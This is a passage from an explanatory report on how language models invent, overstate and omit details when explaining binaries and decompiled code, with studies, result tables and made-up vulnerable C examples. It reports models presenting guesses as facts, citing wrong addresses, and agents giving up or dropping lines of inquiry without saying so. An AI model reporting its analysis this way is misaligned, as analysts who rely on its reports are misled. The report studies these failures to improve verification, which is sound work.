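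### Invented algorithm names

The best direct measurement of invented algorithm names comes from AsmRAG, the malware detector introduced earlier. Karbab built binaries from the public source code of malware families such as Zeus and Carberp, so the source was available for checking. AsmRAG then used GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, to explain suspicious functions.

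For 120 explanations, Karbab had a program check every named algorithm and specific constant against the corresponding source file. Of 527 checkable claims, 11 (2.1 percent) referred to something that wasn't in the source. Most were over-specific algorithm names, like the CRC-32 label discussed earlier. If each of the 11 was in a different explanation, about 9 percent of the explanations contained an invention.

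Searching the source is a good way to catch a cipher or constant that has no basis in the program, but it doesn't show whether the explanation puts a real algorithm in the right place. If a program uses RC4 for its network traffic, a false claim that it also uses RC4 to decode text strings could pass, because the source does contain RC4. The audit covers claims about purpose or behaviour only if they mention an algorithm or constant, and it doesn't check for omissions.

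The check could also make a correct claim look false. A developer might implement CRC-32 in a function called `checksum` without writing the algorithm's name anywhere. A source file may also contain the constant 90 where the disassembly shows 0x5A. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how well the matching program handles such differences.

In AsmRAG's task, the model also had less need to guess than it would with a single function from an unfamiliar program, because it had a matching malware function for comparison. The malware source was public, so the model may have seen some of it in training. A larger evaluation in the same work, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, found that 2.6 percent of 2,148 claims were unsupported, with a higher rate for claims about behaviour than for low-level details. The two evaluations' similar overall rates are reassuring, but both come from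 AsmRAG, and neither is an error rate for models in general.

### Invented functions and library calls

Researchers have tested newer models on rewriting code, but not on explaining it in words. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested decompilation systems that included two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-35B. They generated test inputs for each function with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps varying inputs to reach new parts of the code. They then ran the original and rewritten functions on the same inputs and compared the return values and changes to memory.

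The researchers didn't rely on existing tests because these can miss errors, as happened with a function called `decode6`. It converts a number into a position on a grid whose columns are all six units wide except the last, which is narrower. SK2Decompile, a model trained for decompilation, used a single variable for both the fixed width of six and the width of the last column. Its version passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none reached the last column. For the inputs 100, 16 and 8, the original function gives the position (12, 6), but SK2Decompile's version gives (8, −2).

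The table below shows some of the results. The first two columns of figures cover 291 functions from libraries on GitHub. The last column covers 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. It gives the share in which an input that crashed the original code no longer crashed the rewritten code.

| Method | Compiled | Matched the original on every input | Lost the known crash |
|---|---|---|---|
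| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% | 0% |
| Ghidra, then LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% | 9% |
| Ghidra, then DeGPT with Qwen3.6-35B | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays, then GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 from assembly | 41% | 28% | 4% |

LLM4Decompile, an older model trained for this task, made more of Ghidra's output compile but less of it behave correctly. GLM-5.2 also lost some correct behaviour when it rewrote Hex-Rays output. These results may overstate correctness, because two functions can agree on every test input and still differ on another.

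Liu and colleagues also searched the outputs for names of fields, types and functions that appeared in neither the original source nor the decompiled code. GLM-5.2 introduced 75 fields and 202 function calls in 3,468 rewrites of Hex-Rays output. Working from assembly alone, it introduced 532 fields and 460 calls in 3,502 outputs. This fits the idea that a model invents more when it has less structure to start from. DeGPT, a system that edits the decompiled text in place, introduced no fields and only 20 calls in 3,441 outputs with Qwen3.6-35B, but it also left most of Ghidra's placeholders unchanged.

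A name that the model introduces can still correspond to something real in the program. Liu and colleagues inspected 60 flagged outputs by hand and found that 12 percent of the flagged names had no counterpart in the program. In the other cases, the model had renamed or replaced something real, most often by substituting a standard library call for the developer's own macro or wrapper function.

Replacing a wrapper with the function it calls can also mislead. Suppose a program copies data with a wrapper that checks the length before calling `memcpy`. If a model's explanation mentions only `memcpy`, it leaves out the check and makes a safe copy look dangerous. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53 percent of those with an introduced name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20 percent of those without one. The names may not be the cause, because difficult functions may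 lead a model both to introduce names and to get the behaviour wrong. The gap remained, however, when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length.

### Invented vulnerabilities and safeguards

A model can invent a vulnerability from a familiar dangerous pattern. Descriptions of buffer overflows often include a copy into a fixed-size buffer, so a model may report an overflow when it sees such a copy, without establishing that an attacker can control the length. In Basque and colleagues' experiment, an invented buffer overflow misled three analysts. Leading questions may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that people rating answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. The question "where is the overflow?" assumes that there is one, and a model trained on such ratings may answer as if there were.

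Models can also invent safeguards, such as the safety limit that Codex described in the 2022 quiz. The lost crashes in Liu and colleagues' experiment are a related problem. Some disappeared because a model changed code that the flaw depended on, by introducing a check, a constant or a type of a different size. When GLM-5.2 worked from assembly, 11 of the 66 vulnerable functions that compiled no longer crashed.

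A model tidying the function in the worked example might change the length's type from `int` to `size_t`, C's usual unsigned type for lengths, because a careful programmer would use it. The check would then reject −1, removing the overflow from the rewritten code. An explanation based on that code would correctly describe it as safe, but the binary would still be vulnerable.

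## Overstated claims

An overstated claim is harder to catch than an invented algorithm, because an analyst who checks the file will find the code the claim is about. An explanation can overstate a true observation in four ways. It may assign a purpose to code based only on what the code does, present something that could happen as something that does, call suspicious code an exploitable flaw, or present a likely reading as certain. The code examples below are made up for illustration.

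### From mechanism to purpose

```c
s = socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0);
connect(s, &addr, 16);
send(s, hostname, strlen(hostname), 0);
recv(s, reply, 256, 0);
```

A program might connect to another computer, send it the name of the machine it is running on and wait for up to 256 bytes in return. A model may write that the program "contacts its command-and-control server", meaning the server from which an attacker sends orders to infected machines. Malware does behave like this, but so do licence checks and update services.

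The missing evidence is in what the program does with `reply`. If it compares the first bytes of `reply` with a list of codes and runs another program, uploads a file or deletes one depending on the match, the analyst can say that it executes commands from a server. That doesn't make it malware, since remote support tools work the same way. To say that an attacker controls the server, the analyst needs evidence from outside the function, such as who operates the server at that address or whether the machine's owner agreed to the installation.

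Karbab's evaluation of AsmRAG, the malware detector described earlier, shows how much more often models go wrong about purpose than about mechanism. It split 500 explanations by GPT-OSS 20B into 2,148 claims of three kinds:

| Kind of claim | Claims | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (registers, constants, loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural (control flow, patterns of system calls) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
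| Behavioural (role in an attack, meaning of network traffic) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

Behavioural claims were about a fifth of the total but roughly two thirds of the unsupported ones. A typical failure named a specific command-and-control protocol that nobody could observe in the assembly. (The rows imply an overall unsupported rate of about 2.3 percent, slightly below the 2.6 percent that Karbab gives.)

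For each claim, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, received the assembly of both functions and a written definition of the three verdicts. It had to cite specific instructions before giving its verdict, and it wasn't told which system had written the explanation or which malware family the sample belonged to. Karbab ran the procedure three times and took the majority verdict. The runs agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But three runs of one model can repeat the same mistake, so the comparison with a human matters more.

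The human expert re-labelled 200 claims, and only three disagreements were between "supported" and "unsupported". This is good evidence for the table as a whole but weaker evidence for its last row, because Karbab drew the 200 claims in proportion to the three kinds. Only about 42 of them would have been behavioural, and perhaps three of those unsupported.

Karbab also reports that the judge, like the generator, is prone to over-specific claims about behaviour, and that it rejected such claims at the same rate as the generator produced them. Equal rates don't show that the judge rejected the right claims. If both models tend to favour the same over-specific label, the judge will sometimes accept it, and the 7.3 percent figure is then too low.

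The partly supported claims come closest to exaggerations, because the function's code gives some evidence for them but not enough to establish them on its own. However, a correct description of heavily obfuscated code can also fall into this category. The true rate of exaggeration among behavioural claims could therefore be well below 18.4 percent, the sum of the two columns.

All 500 samples were malware, so a guess at a malicious purpose will be right more often for them than for an unknown program, which may be harmless.

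### From possible to actual

```c
if (DAT_00404010 == 3)
  FUN_00401a20();      /* overwrites the disk */
```

Suppose `FUN_00401a20` wipes the disk only if `DAT_00404010` is 3, but the file sets that value to 1 and no instruction changes it. A model that reads only this function may report that the program wipes the disk. The accurate claim is that the program contains code for wiping the disk, which runs only if `DAT_00404010` is 3.

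To justify the stronger claim, an analyst needs an instruction that can store a 3 at that address, or a run in which the program makes the call. Finding no such instruction doesn't rule out the call, because the program might overwrite that part of memory with settings loaded from a file, and the decompiler would then show no direct reference to the variable.

Both versions of the claim can be useful. Someone cleaning up after an infection needs to know whether this copy of the program could have destroyed data, while someone writing a detection rule may only need to know that the function is there, since another copy may have a different setting. Ordinary software raises the same problem when a developer builds in a large library and uses a small part of it. For example, a program that only downloads files may include a networking library with code for uploading them, and "the program can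 upload files" would then describe the library rather than what the program does.

### From suspicious to exploitable

```c
void set_name(char *dst, char *src, uint n)
{
  memcpy(dst, src, n);
}

/* in the only function that calls it */
char name[32];
if (n <= 32)
  set_name(name, src, n);
```

A model that sees only `set_name` may report a buffer overflow, because the function copies any number of bytes its caller requests. But the only caller limits the length to 32, the size of the buffer. The negative-length trick from the worked example also fails, because `n` is unsigned.

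The claim "`set_name` doesn't check the length" is supported and worth reporting, since a later version of the program might pass the function a length greater than the buffer. To call the missing check a vulnerability, the analyst has to find a caller that lets such a length through and show that an attacker can influence it. To call it exploitable, the analyst also has to show that the attacker can gain something from the memory that the copy overwrites, because an overflow may only crash the program.

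A model that flags a copy operation because it looks dangerous will miss a check that makes it safe. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* with TrapEval, a framework built on real C and C++ code. Their results therefore apply to source code, which keeps the names and types that a stripped binary has lost.

They fine-tuned five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, meaning that they trained existing models further on this one task. The training examples consisted of vulnerable functions and unrelated normal functions. In one version, each model learned to output only a verdict. In the other, it also learned to write out step-by-step reasoning, which a stronger model had prepared. Huang and colleagues then tested the models on vulnerable functions and the repaired versions of such functions. The repaired code does the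 same job and often differs by only a line or two, so a model that has learned what kind of code tends to be vulnerable gets little help from that. The table shows the share of functions each model flagged as vulnerable:

| Model | Verdict only: vulnerable | Verdict only: repaired | With reasoning: vulnerable | With reasoning: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 94% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98% | 94% | 64% | 61% |
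| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 94% | 69% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 97% | 95% | 46% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97% | 95% | 59% | 54% |

The verdict-only models flagged nearly everything in this test, although they had flagged only 22 to 30 percent of unrelated normal functions. They seem to have learned what vulnerable code is usually for and what it looks like, so a repair made almost no difference. Written reasoning made the models more cautious but little better at telling a flaw from its repair. It sharply reduced false alarms, but it also reduced the number of real flaws found by about as much, and the gap between the flagging rates for vulnerable and repaired code stayed at two to six percentage points.

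Training directly on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions didn't solve the problem, since accuracy afterward ranged from 52 to 58 percent. The extra training didn't cause the problem either, because Qwen3-8B flagged 28 percent of the vulnerable functions and 25 percent of the repaired ones before any fine-tuning.

In another test, Huang and colleagues changed how the code looked but not what it did, for instance by renaming functions or inserting blocks that can never run. The F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, fell by about 4 to 7 points for the verdict-only models and mostly by about one point or less for models trained with reasoning.

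They also had a language model, Qwen3.5-plus, sort the failed explanations into eight types of error. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the test on repaired code, misreading control flow accounted for 32 percent of the false alarms. This type includes treating unreachable code as reachable, as in the disk-wiping example. Errors about what library functions do accounted for nearly 18 percent. Other types include reading a snippet without its callers, as in the `set_name` example, and reporting theoretical risks that don't meet the definition of the claimed vulnerability. The percentages are rough because one model assigned all the labels.

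These figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models would probably have the same problem, but they tested none. The labels, which come from developers' repair commits, are also noisy, and the researchers could say only that more than half of those in each source dataset are accurate. Wrongly labelled pairs would push even a perfect detector towards a chance score. The method is more useful than the numbers, because anyone with a vulnerable program and its patched version can give both to a model and see whether the explanation changes.

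### From likely to certain

```c
n = *(uint *)(msg + 4);
if (n > msg_size)
  return -1;
```

If a function reads a number `n` from offset 4 of a message and checks that it doesn't exceed the message's length, a model will probably explain that "the header stores the length of the data at offset 4", and it will probably be right. But `n` could also be the position where the data begins, which mustn't lie beyond the end of the message either. If the program later copies `n` bytes, the field is a length, and if it adds `n` to the address of the message, the field is a position. Until someone has checked the later code, the explanation should include "probably" so that readers know the question is still open.

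G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (March 2026) describes how such guesses end up in malware reports as facts. It is a first-hand account by one of the security company's analysts, who has 11 years in the field. The analyst had seen people receive praise for posting convincing AI-written reports that were full of mistakes and assumptions. Some security researchers said they regularly pasted obfuscated code into a chat and took the model's cleaned-up version as factual.

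To test the models properly, the analyst gave them analysis tools on two virtual machines, one isolated for running malware. The first sample was an Office document that exploited a flaw in Equation Editor, a component for writing formulas. GPT 5.1-mini labelled the document clean because it contained no macros, the small programs that Office files can carry. The document did lack macros, but it could still be malicious in other ways. GPT 5.1 accurately reported that the file was unusual and that it had found no proof of anything malicious. It found the attack once the analyst told it where to look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the likely attack without that hint.

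GPT 5.1-mini also reported decalage.info as a very suspicious domain. It is the website of oletools, the toolkit used to examine the document, and oletools prints the address in its output. The domain was not part of the sample, so strictly this is a hallucination, and by calling it suspicious the model presented it as evidence against the file. GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake.

The analyst continued with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus, using samples they had already written reports about so that errors would be easy to spot. The models had to list the steps for verifying each result and then recheck critical details such as addresses, file hashes and registry keys. After as many as five passes, the reports still frequently contained mistakes in key points, including indicators of compromise (the traits that other defenders use to search for an infection), how files were related, and where the malware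 installed itself to survive a restart.

Verdicts were the worst part of the models' output. The models often misjudged how important a finding was because they made wrong assumptions and drew conclusions too early. When they had access to results from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners, they mostly based their verdicts on those. This was especially unhelpful for G DATA's analyst, who receives samples because scanners have failed on them. Telling the models never to use VirusTotal for a verdict only partly helped.

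In the same account, the analyst is enthusiastic about claims that a computer can test. On a sample that had taken the analyst about six hours, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working decryption script in 30 minutes. Running a script shows whether it recovers the hidden files, although the analyst warns that a script could simply print an invented server address. A verdict can't be tested this way. G DATA gives no error counts, and one person's experience can't show how common these mistakes are, but the analyst knew the samples well enough to recognise an unjustified claim.

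### Whether summarising inflates claims

Summarising may cause part of the problem, because it removes conditions to save space. "Copies at most 64 bytes when the login routine calls it" easily becomes "copies at most 64 bytes". The best measurements of this come from research on summarising scientific papers.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a result about a specific group stated as a general truth, a past finding put in the present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation. One study found that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option"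 for such patients and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

The researchers also had summaries of 100 medical articles written by human experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. In a separate test on abstracts, summaries by three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals either. Summarizing a text therefore doesn't have to overstate its claims, at least when the writer knows the field and writes for other specialists.

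Most models broadened conclusions more often when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek did so for 29 percent of the abstracts with a plain request, and for 67 percent when the prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The rate rose from 48 to 61 percent for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 14 to 8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that training may be one reason models tend to broaden conclusions in general, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

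Their measure doesn't fit code exactly. It counts broader wording, whether or not the broader claim is true, and it treats the present tense as a warning sign. The present tense is normal in a description of a function, since the function does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state. A scientific abstract also contains many of the limits on its claims, so a summariser only has to keep them. Disassembly contains no sentence such as "only when the login routine calls it". The model has to work out that condition from the callers before it can preserve it, and this extra step can introduce another error.

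*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examined reports that several current agents wrote from written sources. The agents frequently oversimplified or drew conclusions that their cited evidence didn't support, and they often hadn't read the cited documents properly. An agent that works through a program for an hour and then condenses its own notes into a malware report could make a similar mistake by basing its verdict on a function it had only skimmed.

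## Missing details

Rereading an explanation won't reveal what it leaves out, because every claim in it may be true.

The function below, another invented example, handles a network message whose first byte is a slot number. `DAT_00305020` is a table of 16 eight-byte addresses, and `FUN_00102a10` returns 0 if a message has a valid format. Elsewhere, the program treats the sender as logged in whenever `DAT_003050a0` is not 0.

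```c
int FUN_00102b40(byte *msg, uint len)
{
  byte *copy;

  if (msg[0] > 16)
    return -1;
  copy = malloc(len);
  memcpy(copy, msg, len);
  DAT_00305020[msg[0]] = copy;
  if (FUN_00102a10(copy) != 0) {
    free(copy);
    return -2;
  }
  DAT_003050a0 = 1;
  return 0;
}
```

A model might summarise it like this:

> The function checks the slot number, stores a copy of the message in a table and validates its format. It returns 0 on success and a negative number on failure.

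The code supports every claim in this summary, but the summary leaves out at least four details that matter for security:

| Missing detail | What the code does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one bound | Accepts slot 16, although the slots run from 0 to 15 | The function writes an address just past the end of the table |
| Side effect | Sets `DAT_003050a0` to 1 after a valid message | The function logs the sender in |
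| Error path | Frees the copy but leaves its address in the table | A later read of that slot uses memory the program has released |
| Absent check | Never tests whether `malloc` succeeded | If memory runs out, the program tries to copy to address 0 and crashes |

Together, the first two let a sender log in with a malformed message. The table takes up 128 bytes, so it ends where the login flag, `DAT_003050a0`, begins. A malformed message for slot 16 overwrites the flag with an address, which is almost never 0. The format check then fails and the function returns -2, but the sender is already logged in.

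If the developer fixed all this by changing 16 to 15, clearing the slot after freeing the copy and checking the result of `malloc`, every word of the summary would still be true. The reader therefore can't tell from the summary whether the binary contains the flawed function or the repaired one.

Details like these take up very little text. The off-by-one error is a single wrong digit. An absent check takes up no text, so a model can report it only by working out what should have been there.

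### Where details disappear

A detail can disappear before the model receives any code. Ghidra, for example, removes blocks that its analysis marks as unreachable, and by default leaves only a warning comment in their place. If the analysis is wrong, the decompiled code is missing a real branch. C++ exception handlers can also disappear, because a program finds them through tables instead of ordinary jumps, and a decompiler that doesn't follow the tables won't show the handlers. Other details remain in the decompiled code but are easy to miss, like the signed length in the earlier worked example.

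The tools between the decompiler and the model also select which code the model sees. A plugin that sends only one function leaves out any checks in that function's callers. An agent can request more code, but it often requests small pieces. *Implicit Patterns in LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2026) prints a sequence of 26 commands that an agent used to examine a program. Five displayed the disassembly of a whole function, and nine displayed only 5 to 30 instructions before or after a particular address. If a length check is 40 instructions before that address, the model won't see it unless the agent requests more code. Some tools also cut off long output, and if they don't mark the cut, the function appears to end there.

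A model can omit details of a long function even when it receives all the code. For example, a 300-line function might consist mostly of AES encryption, with one branch near the end that skips the encryption when a debug setting is on. A model that recognises AES may describe only the encryption, since the branch is a small part of the text. The summary won't show whether the model failed to detect the branch or detected it and left it out. If the model did detect the branch, it can mention it when asked.

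An agent may summarise its own work several times before it writes the final report, and each summary drops some details. The sessions that Li and colleagues recorded were too long for the models' context windows, so their system restarted the model at intervals with a short summary of the findings so far and the current focus. The researchers report that these summaries added nothing that wasn't already in the record, but they didn't measure what the summaries left out. A function that looked harmless at step 20 may no longer be mentioned anywhere in the model's context at step 120.

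### What agents never examine

Li and colleagues studied how agents choose which code to follow. They took programs from the firmware of Linux-based devices and used a static analysis tool to select those likely to pass untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Removing programs with duplicate filenames left 521. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 each analysed every program once, using Ghidra and the disassembler radare2. The researchers prompted the models to find routes by which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command.

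The researchers kept one session per program, usually the longest complete one. This gave them 99,563 steps, with a median of 160 per session. Each step consists of the agent's written reasoning, a command and the tool's output. The researchers then wrote rules to find four patterns in the reasoning text. A "path" means a line of investigation, such as one from a network message to a particular function call.

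| Pattern | What the agent does | Share of sessions | Average per session | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pruning | Drops a path and doesn't return to it | 83.5% | 6.4 | Throughout, with a slight peak past the middle |
| Path-dependent lock-in | Stays on a path once it has chosen it | 97.6% | 18.5 | 24% in the first tenth of the session |
| Targeted backtracking | Returns to a path it had put aside | 93.8% | 1.9 | 47% in the last tenth |
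| Knowledge-guided prioritisation | Ranks paths by their resemblance to known flaws and risky functions | 97.6% | 27.0 | Throughout |

Early pruning can leave the agent's own questions unanswered. In a program called pptp-ondemand, the agent noted that `main` called a function from three places and that it needed to check whether an attacker could control the arguments in each call. A few steps later it found a buffer overflow inside the function, concentrated on that, and didn't go back to the calls. The overflow may well be real, but a report based on this session would have to leave out which of the three calls can trigger it.

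Lock-in can keep the agent pursuing its first idea despite evidence against it. In the program 3322ip, the agent found that `main` called `doSystemCmd`, which runs system commands, at four addresses. It kept tracing data towards these calls even when its findings weakened its hypothesis, and didn't turn to other dangerous functions. The 26 commands mentioned above appear to come from the same program, and they examine the code around three of the four calls. The full session had 187 steps, so the agent may have examined the fourth at another point. The agent later backtracked to a possibility it had put aside, and found that a function for setting up network connections also passed text to `doSystemCmd`.

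The rules found 3,339 cases of pruning and only 995 of backtracking, which suggests that agents don't return to most of the paths they drop. This result is partly a matter of definition, because the rules count a case as pruning only if the agent doesn't signal a return to the path and the session continues for at least 20 more steps. The rules also depend on what the agent writes, so they miss any path that it abandons without saying so.

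Li and colleagues didn't measure how much code the agents left unexamined or which vulnerabilities they missed. The agents reported at least one vulnerability in 198 of the 521 sessions. In the other 323, it's unclear from the data whether the program had no vulnerabilities or the agent never reached them. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models may search more thoroughly.

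An agent has to prune paths in a large program because nobody can follow them all. Pruning becomes an omission when the final explanation doesn't mention what the agent dropped. For example, an agent could report "No command injection found" whether it traced all four calls or only one. Prioritisation can also make an agent miss unusual flaws. An agent that looks first for calls to risky functions may never get to the login flag in the example above, because an ordinary assignment to a table changes it.

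More time helps agents less than one might expect. Benkraouda and colleagues used their scoring framework, Reveree, to test nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard puzzles, agents recovered the program's structure but stalled at stages that require understanding, such as stating the conditions a valid input must meet. Half of the 852 failed runs ended when the budget ran out, and a quarter ended because the agent gave up, which a version of Codex did in 98 percent of its failures.

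The researchers then repeated some of the failed runs with the obstacle removed. With settings that made Codex persist, 10 to 15 percent of the runs succeeded. With a larger budget, 14 percent succeeded for Opus 4.7 and 10 percent for GPT-5. The samples were small, at 28 to 47 runs each, but in all of them most runs still failed. An agent can have the relevant code and time to spare, and still not extract the condition that matters.

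Reveree scores the stages an agent reached, not the explanation it wrote, so it doesn't measure how often explanations omit details. It does show why a correct answer is poor evidence of a complete analysis. An agent can sometimes get the hidden text without working out the conditions in between, and its explanation of the program would then leave them out.

### Behaviour lost in rewritten code

Some analysts have a model rewrite the decompiled code as cleaner C and read that version instead. The rewrite can also omit details, but researchers can detect many of these omissions by running both versions on the same inputs.

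In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, rewriting Ghidra's output with LLM4Decompile made more of it compile but less of it match the original. Of the 291 GitHub functions, 137 matched both before and after the rewriting, 77 matched only before, and 42 matched only after.

Few of the functions whose behavior changed showed any sign of an error. Of all the GitHub functions, 23 percent compiled and ran after LLM4Decompile rewrote them, but returned a different result or left different values in memory. Only about 5 percent crashed where the original didn't.

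Decompiled code can lose the same kinds of detail as summaries. In one function, SK2Decompile dropped a cast, which converts a value to another type in C. In another, LLM4Decompile used a narrower type for the unsigned numbers that held an image's dimensions, so large values no longer fit.

LLM4Decompile also changed a check in `decode6`, the function that converts a number into a position on a grid. The original divides to find the column and then compares it with the last column's number. The rewritten version multiplies instead, which gives the same answer for small numbers. For a width of 10 billion and a height of 1 billion, the product is too large for a signed 64-bit number and wraps around to a negative value. The function then treats the first column as the last. An attacker might use such sizes, although no ordinary caller would.

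Tests supplied with the functions often miss these changes. Across three established test collections, 12,133 decompiled outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9 percent of them behaved differently on inputs that Liu and colleagues generated. Of the outputs that behaved differently, 77 percent gave a different result without crashing. The 12,133 include outputs from plain decompilers, which rarely diverged.

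Rewriting can also remove most of the placeholders that warn a reader about gaps in the decompiled code, even when the model guesses the missing details correctly. LLM4Decompile removed 4,253 of the 4,358 placeholder types, generated names and raw offsets in its input, while DeGPT removed only 614 of 3,938.

The consequences are most serious for vulnerable code. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, compared with 85 for Ghidra alone. But 25 of the 183 no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw. Of the 73 vulnerable functions whose behaviour changed or whose crash vanished, Ghidra's decompiled version had already diverged on only nine. For some of the other 64, Ghidra's version didn't compile, so the comparison can't show where the change began.

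A larger set of tests appears in *SoK*, the October 2026 review of source-code recovery. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge" and common to many reviews, including the one that counted 246 papers.) The researchers compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 samples. They checked whether each method's output compiled with the interface that the function's callers expect, and whether it then passed tests of its behaviour. The last column below divides the second figure by the first:

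| Method | Compiled with the right interface | Passed the tests | Share of compiled code that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 91% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 62% |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | 42% | 26% | 62% |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 83% |
| SCCDEC, from assembly | 18% | 7% | 39% |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% | 36% |
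| Nova, from assembly | 9% | 3% | 33% |

Agent4Decompile does best because it sends compiler errors and the results of running the code back to the model for repair. It also improved readability least among the methods that start from decompiled code, gaining 0.05 points on a scale that compares readability with Ghidra's output, while FidelityGPT gained 0.42. In a separate test on 50 functions, one round of compiler feedback raised the number that passed by about a quarter but reduced the readability gain by 18 percent. Clean, natural-looking code is therefore not evidence that a model kept all the details.

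These figures don't describe the best models available, because the researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model, for the methods that use a general-purpose model. A test can also fail for reasons other than a change in behaviour. When the researchers tried other languages, 80 to 88 percent of the C++ and Rust outputs compiled but had the wrong signature, meaning the wrong parameters or return type. The test program couldn't call them, so the code inside was never tested. By contrast, 82 percent of the Fortran outputs ran and produced wrong results. The table above largely avoids the signature problem because its first column counts only code with the right interface.

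### Measuring omissions fairly

Researchers measure omissions less often than invented details because omissions are harder to check automatically. Karbab was able to use a program to search the source code for every algorithm name, but measuring omissions requires an expert to first list what the explanation should cover.

A researcher can get some of the facts for this list with less work by using pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, like those that Huang and colleagues used to test verdicts. The repair shows which detail matters, so the researcher can check whether a summary of the vulnerable version mentions it. The researcher would need to compile both versions and confirm that the difference still appears in the machine instructions. The pairs also cover only flaws that a developer has already found and fixed.

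A fair test for omissions would set a length limit and state the reader's task in the prompt. A model limited to 50 words and not told what the reader needs can't reasonably be expected to include every error path. Giving human experts the same limit would show how many of the omissions come from the limit itself.

The test should also record what the model received at each step. Suppose the final report on the example function doesn't mention the login flag. If the flag is missing from the decompiled code, a better model wouldn't have helped. If it appears in the code but not in the agent's notes after a restart, the agent dropped it when condensing its findings. If it is still in the notes, the agent left it out while writing the report. Each case needs a different fix, and a single omission rate wouldn't show which one applies.

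Automated grades need to be checked against human judgement, because an automated judge can report omissions that aren't there. Benkraouda and colleagues compared their judge with a human expert on 15 runs. Agreement was lowest, at 12 of 15, on whether the agent had stated the conditions for a valid input. Across all the stages, the judge and the expert disagreed seven times, and in six of those cases the judge did not give credit that the expert gave. Four of the seven disagreements came from a single run, so the sample is too small to estimate the size of the bias.

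Running the code avoids the need for a judge but can miss rare branches. Liu and colleagues generated inputs for the vulnerable functions that reached, on average, 84 percent of a function's lines and 74 percent of its branches. A model could change an error path in a branch the inputs never reached and still match the original on every input.

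## Checking an explanation against the program itself

The binary is the only evidence that doesn't depend on what a model wrote about it. An analyst can check each claim in the explanation against the binary, then search the code for details the explanation leaves out.

### Testing the claims

The steps run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Split the explanation into claims.
2. Find the address of the code behind each claim.
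3. Read the instructions at that address.
4. Check the constants, strings, imports and callers that the claim depends on.
5. Run the code in isolation if reading doesn't settle the question.

An analyst who skips the first step may find a checksum loop and also accept a wrong name for the algorithm, like the CRC-32 label discussed earlier.

The second step catches invented claims. If nobody can find code behind a claim, the claim is probably false, and in the Turbo Pascal case a search for two bytes was enough to show this. A model will usually supply an address if asked, but the address may lead to unrelated code. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* (March 2026), the security company's account of its own malware analysis system, describes a familiar kind of report that looks plausible until a reviewer checks the addresses and finds that half the cited functions are wrong.

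An analyst can't confirm that something never happens by looking at a single address in the program. To check the claim "the program never writes to disk", the analyst has to list every place where it could, such as each call to a function that writes files, and rule out each one.

Some researchers now test a model's ability to link claims to evidence as a separate skill. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) gives models four tasks based on the workflow identified in an earlier study of 21 malware analysts at 18 companies. One task is to connect low-level signs in the code to a malicious capability and cite the evidence. *Malaika* (2026) describes a malware analysis system that looks for such evidence across the program before reporting a behaviour.

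Reading the instructions catches claims that get the mechanism wrong, such as a reversed condition or the wrong operation. Reading them in the disassembly also catches mistakes that the model copied from the decompiler, which an analyst would miss by checking the explanation against the same decompiled code. In the survey of 153 practitioners that Basque and colleagues ran before their experiment, 59 percent mainly gave models decompiled code and 28 percent mainly gave them machine code. Reading disassembly is slow, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would change what the analyst does next.

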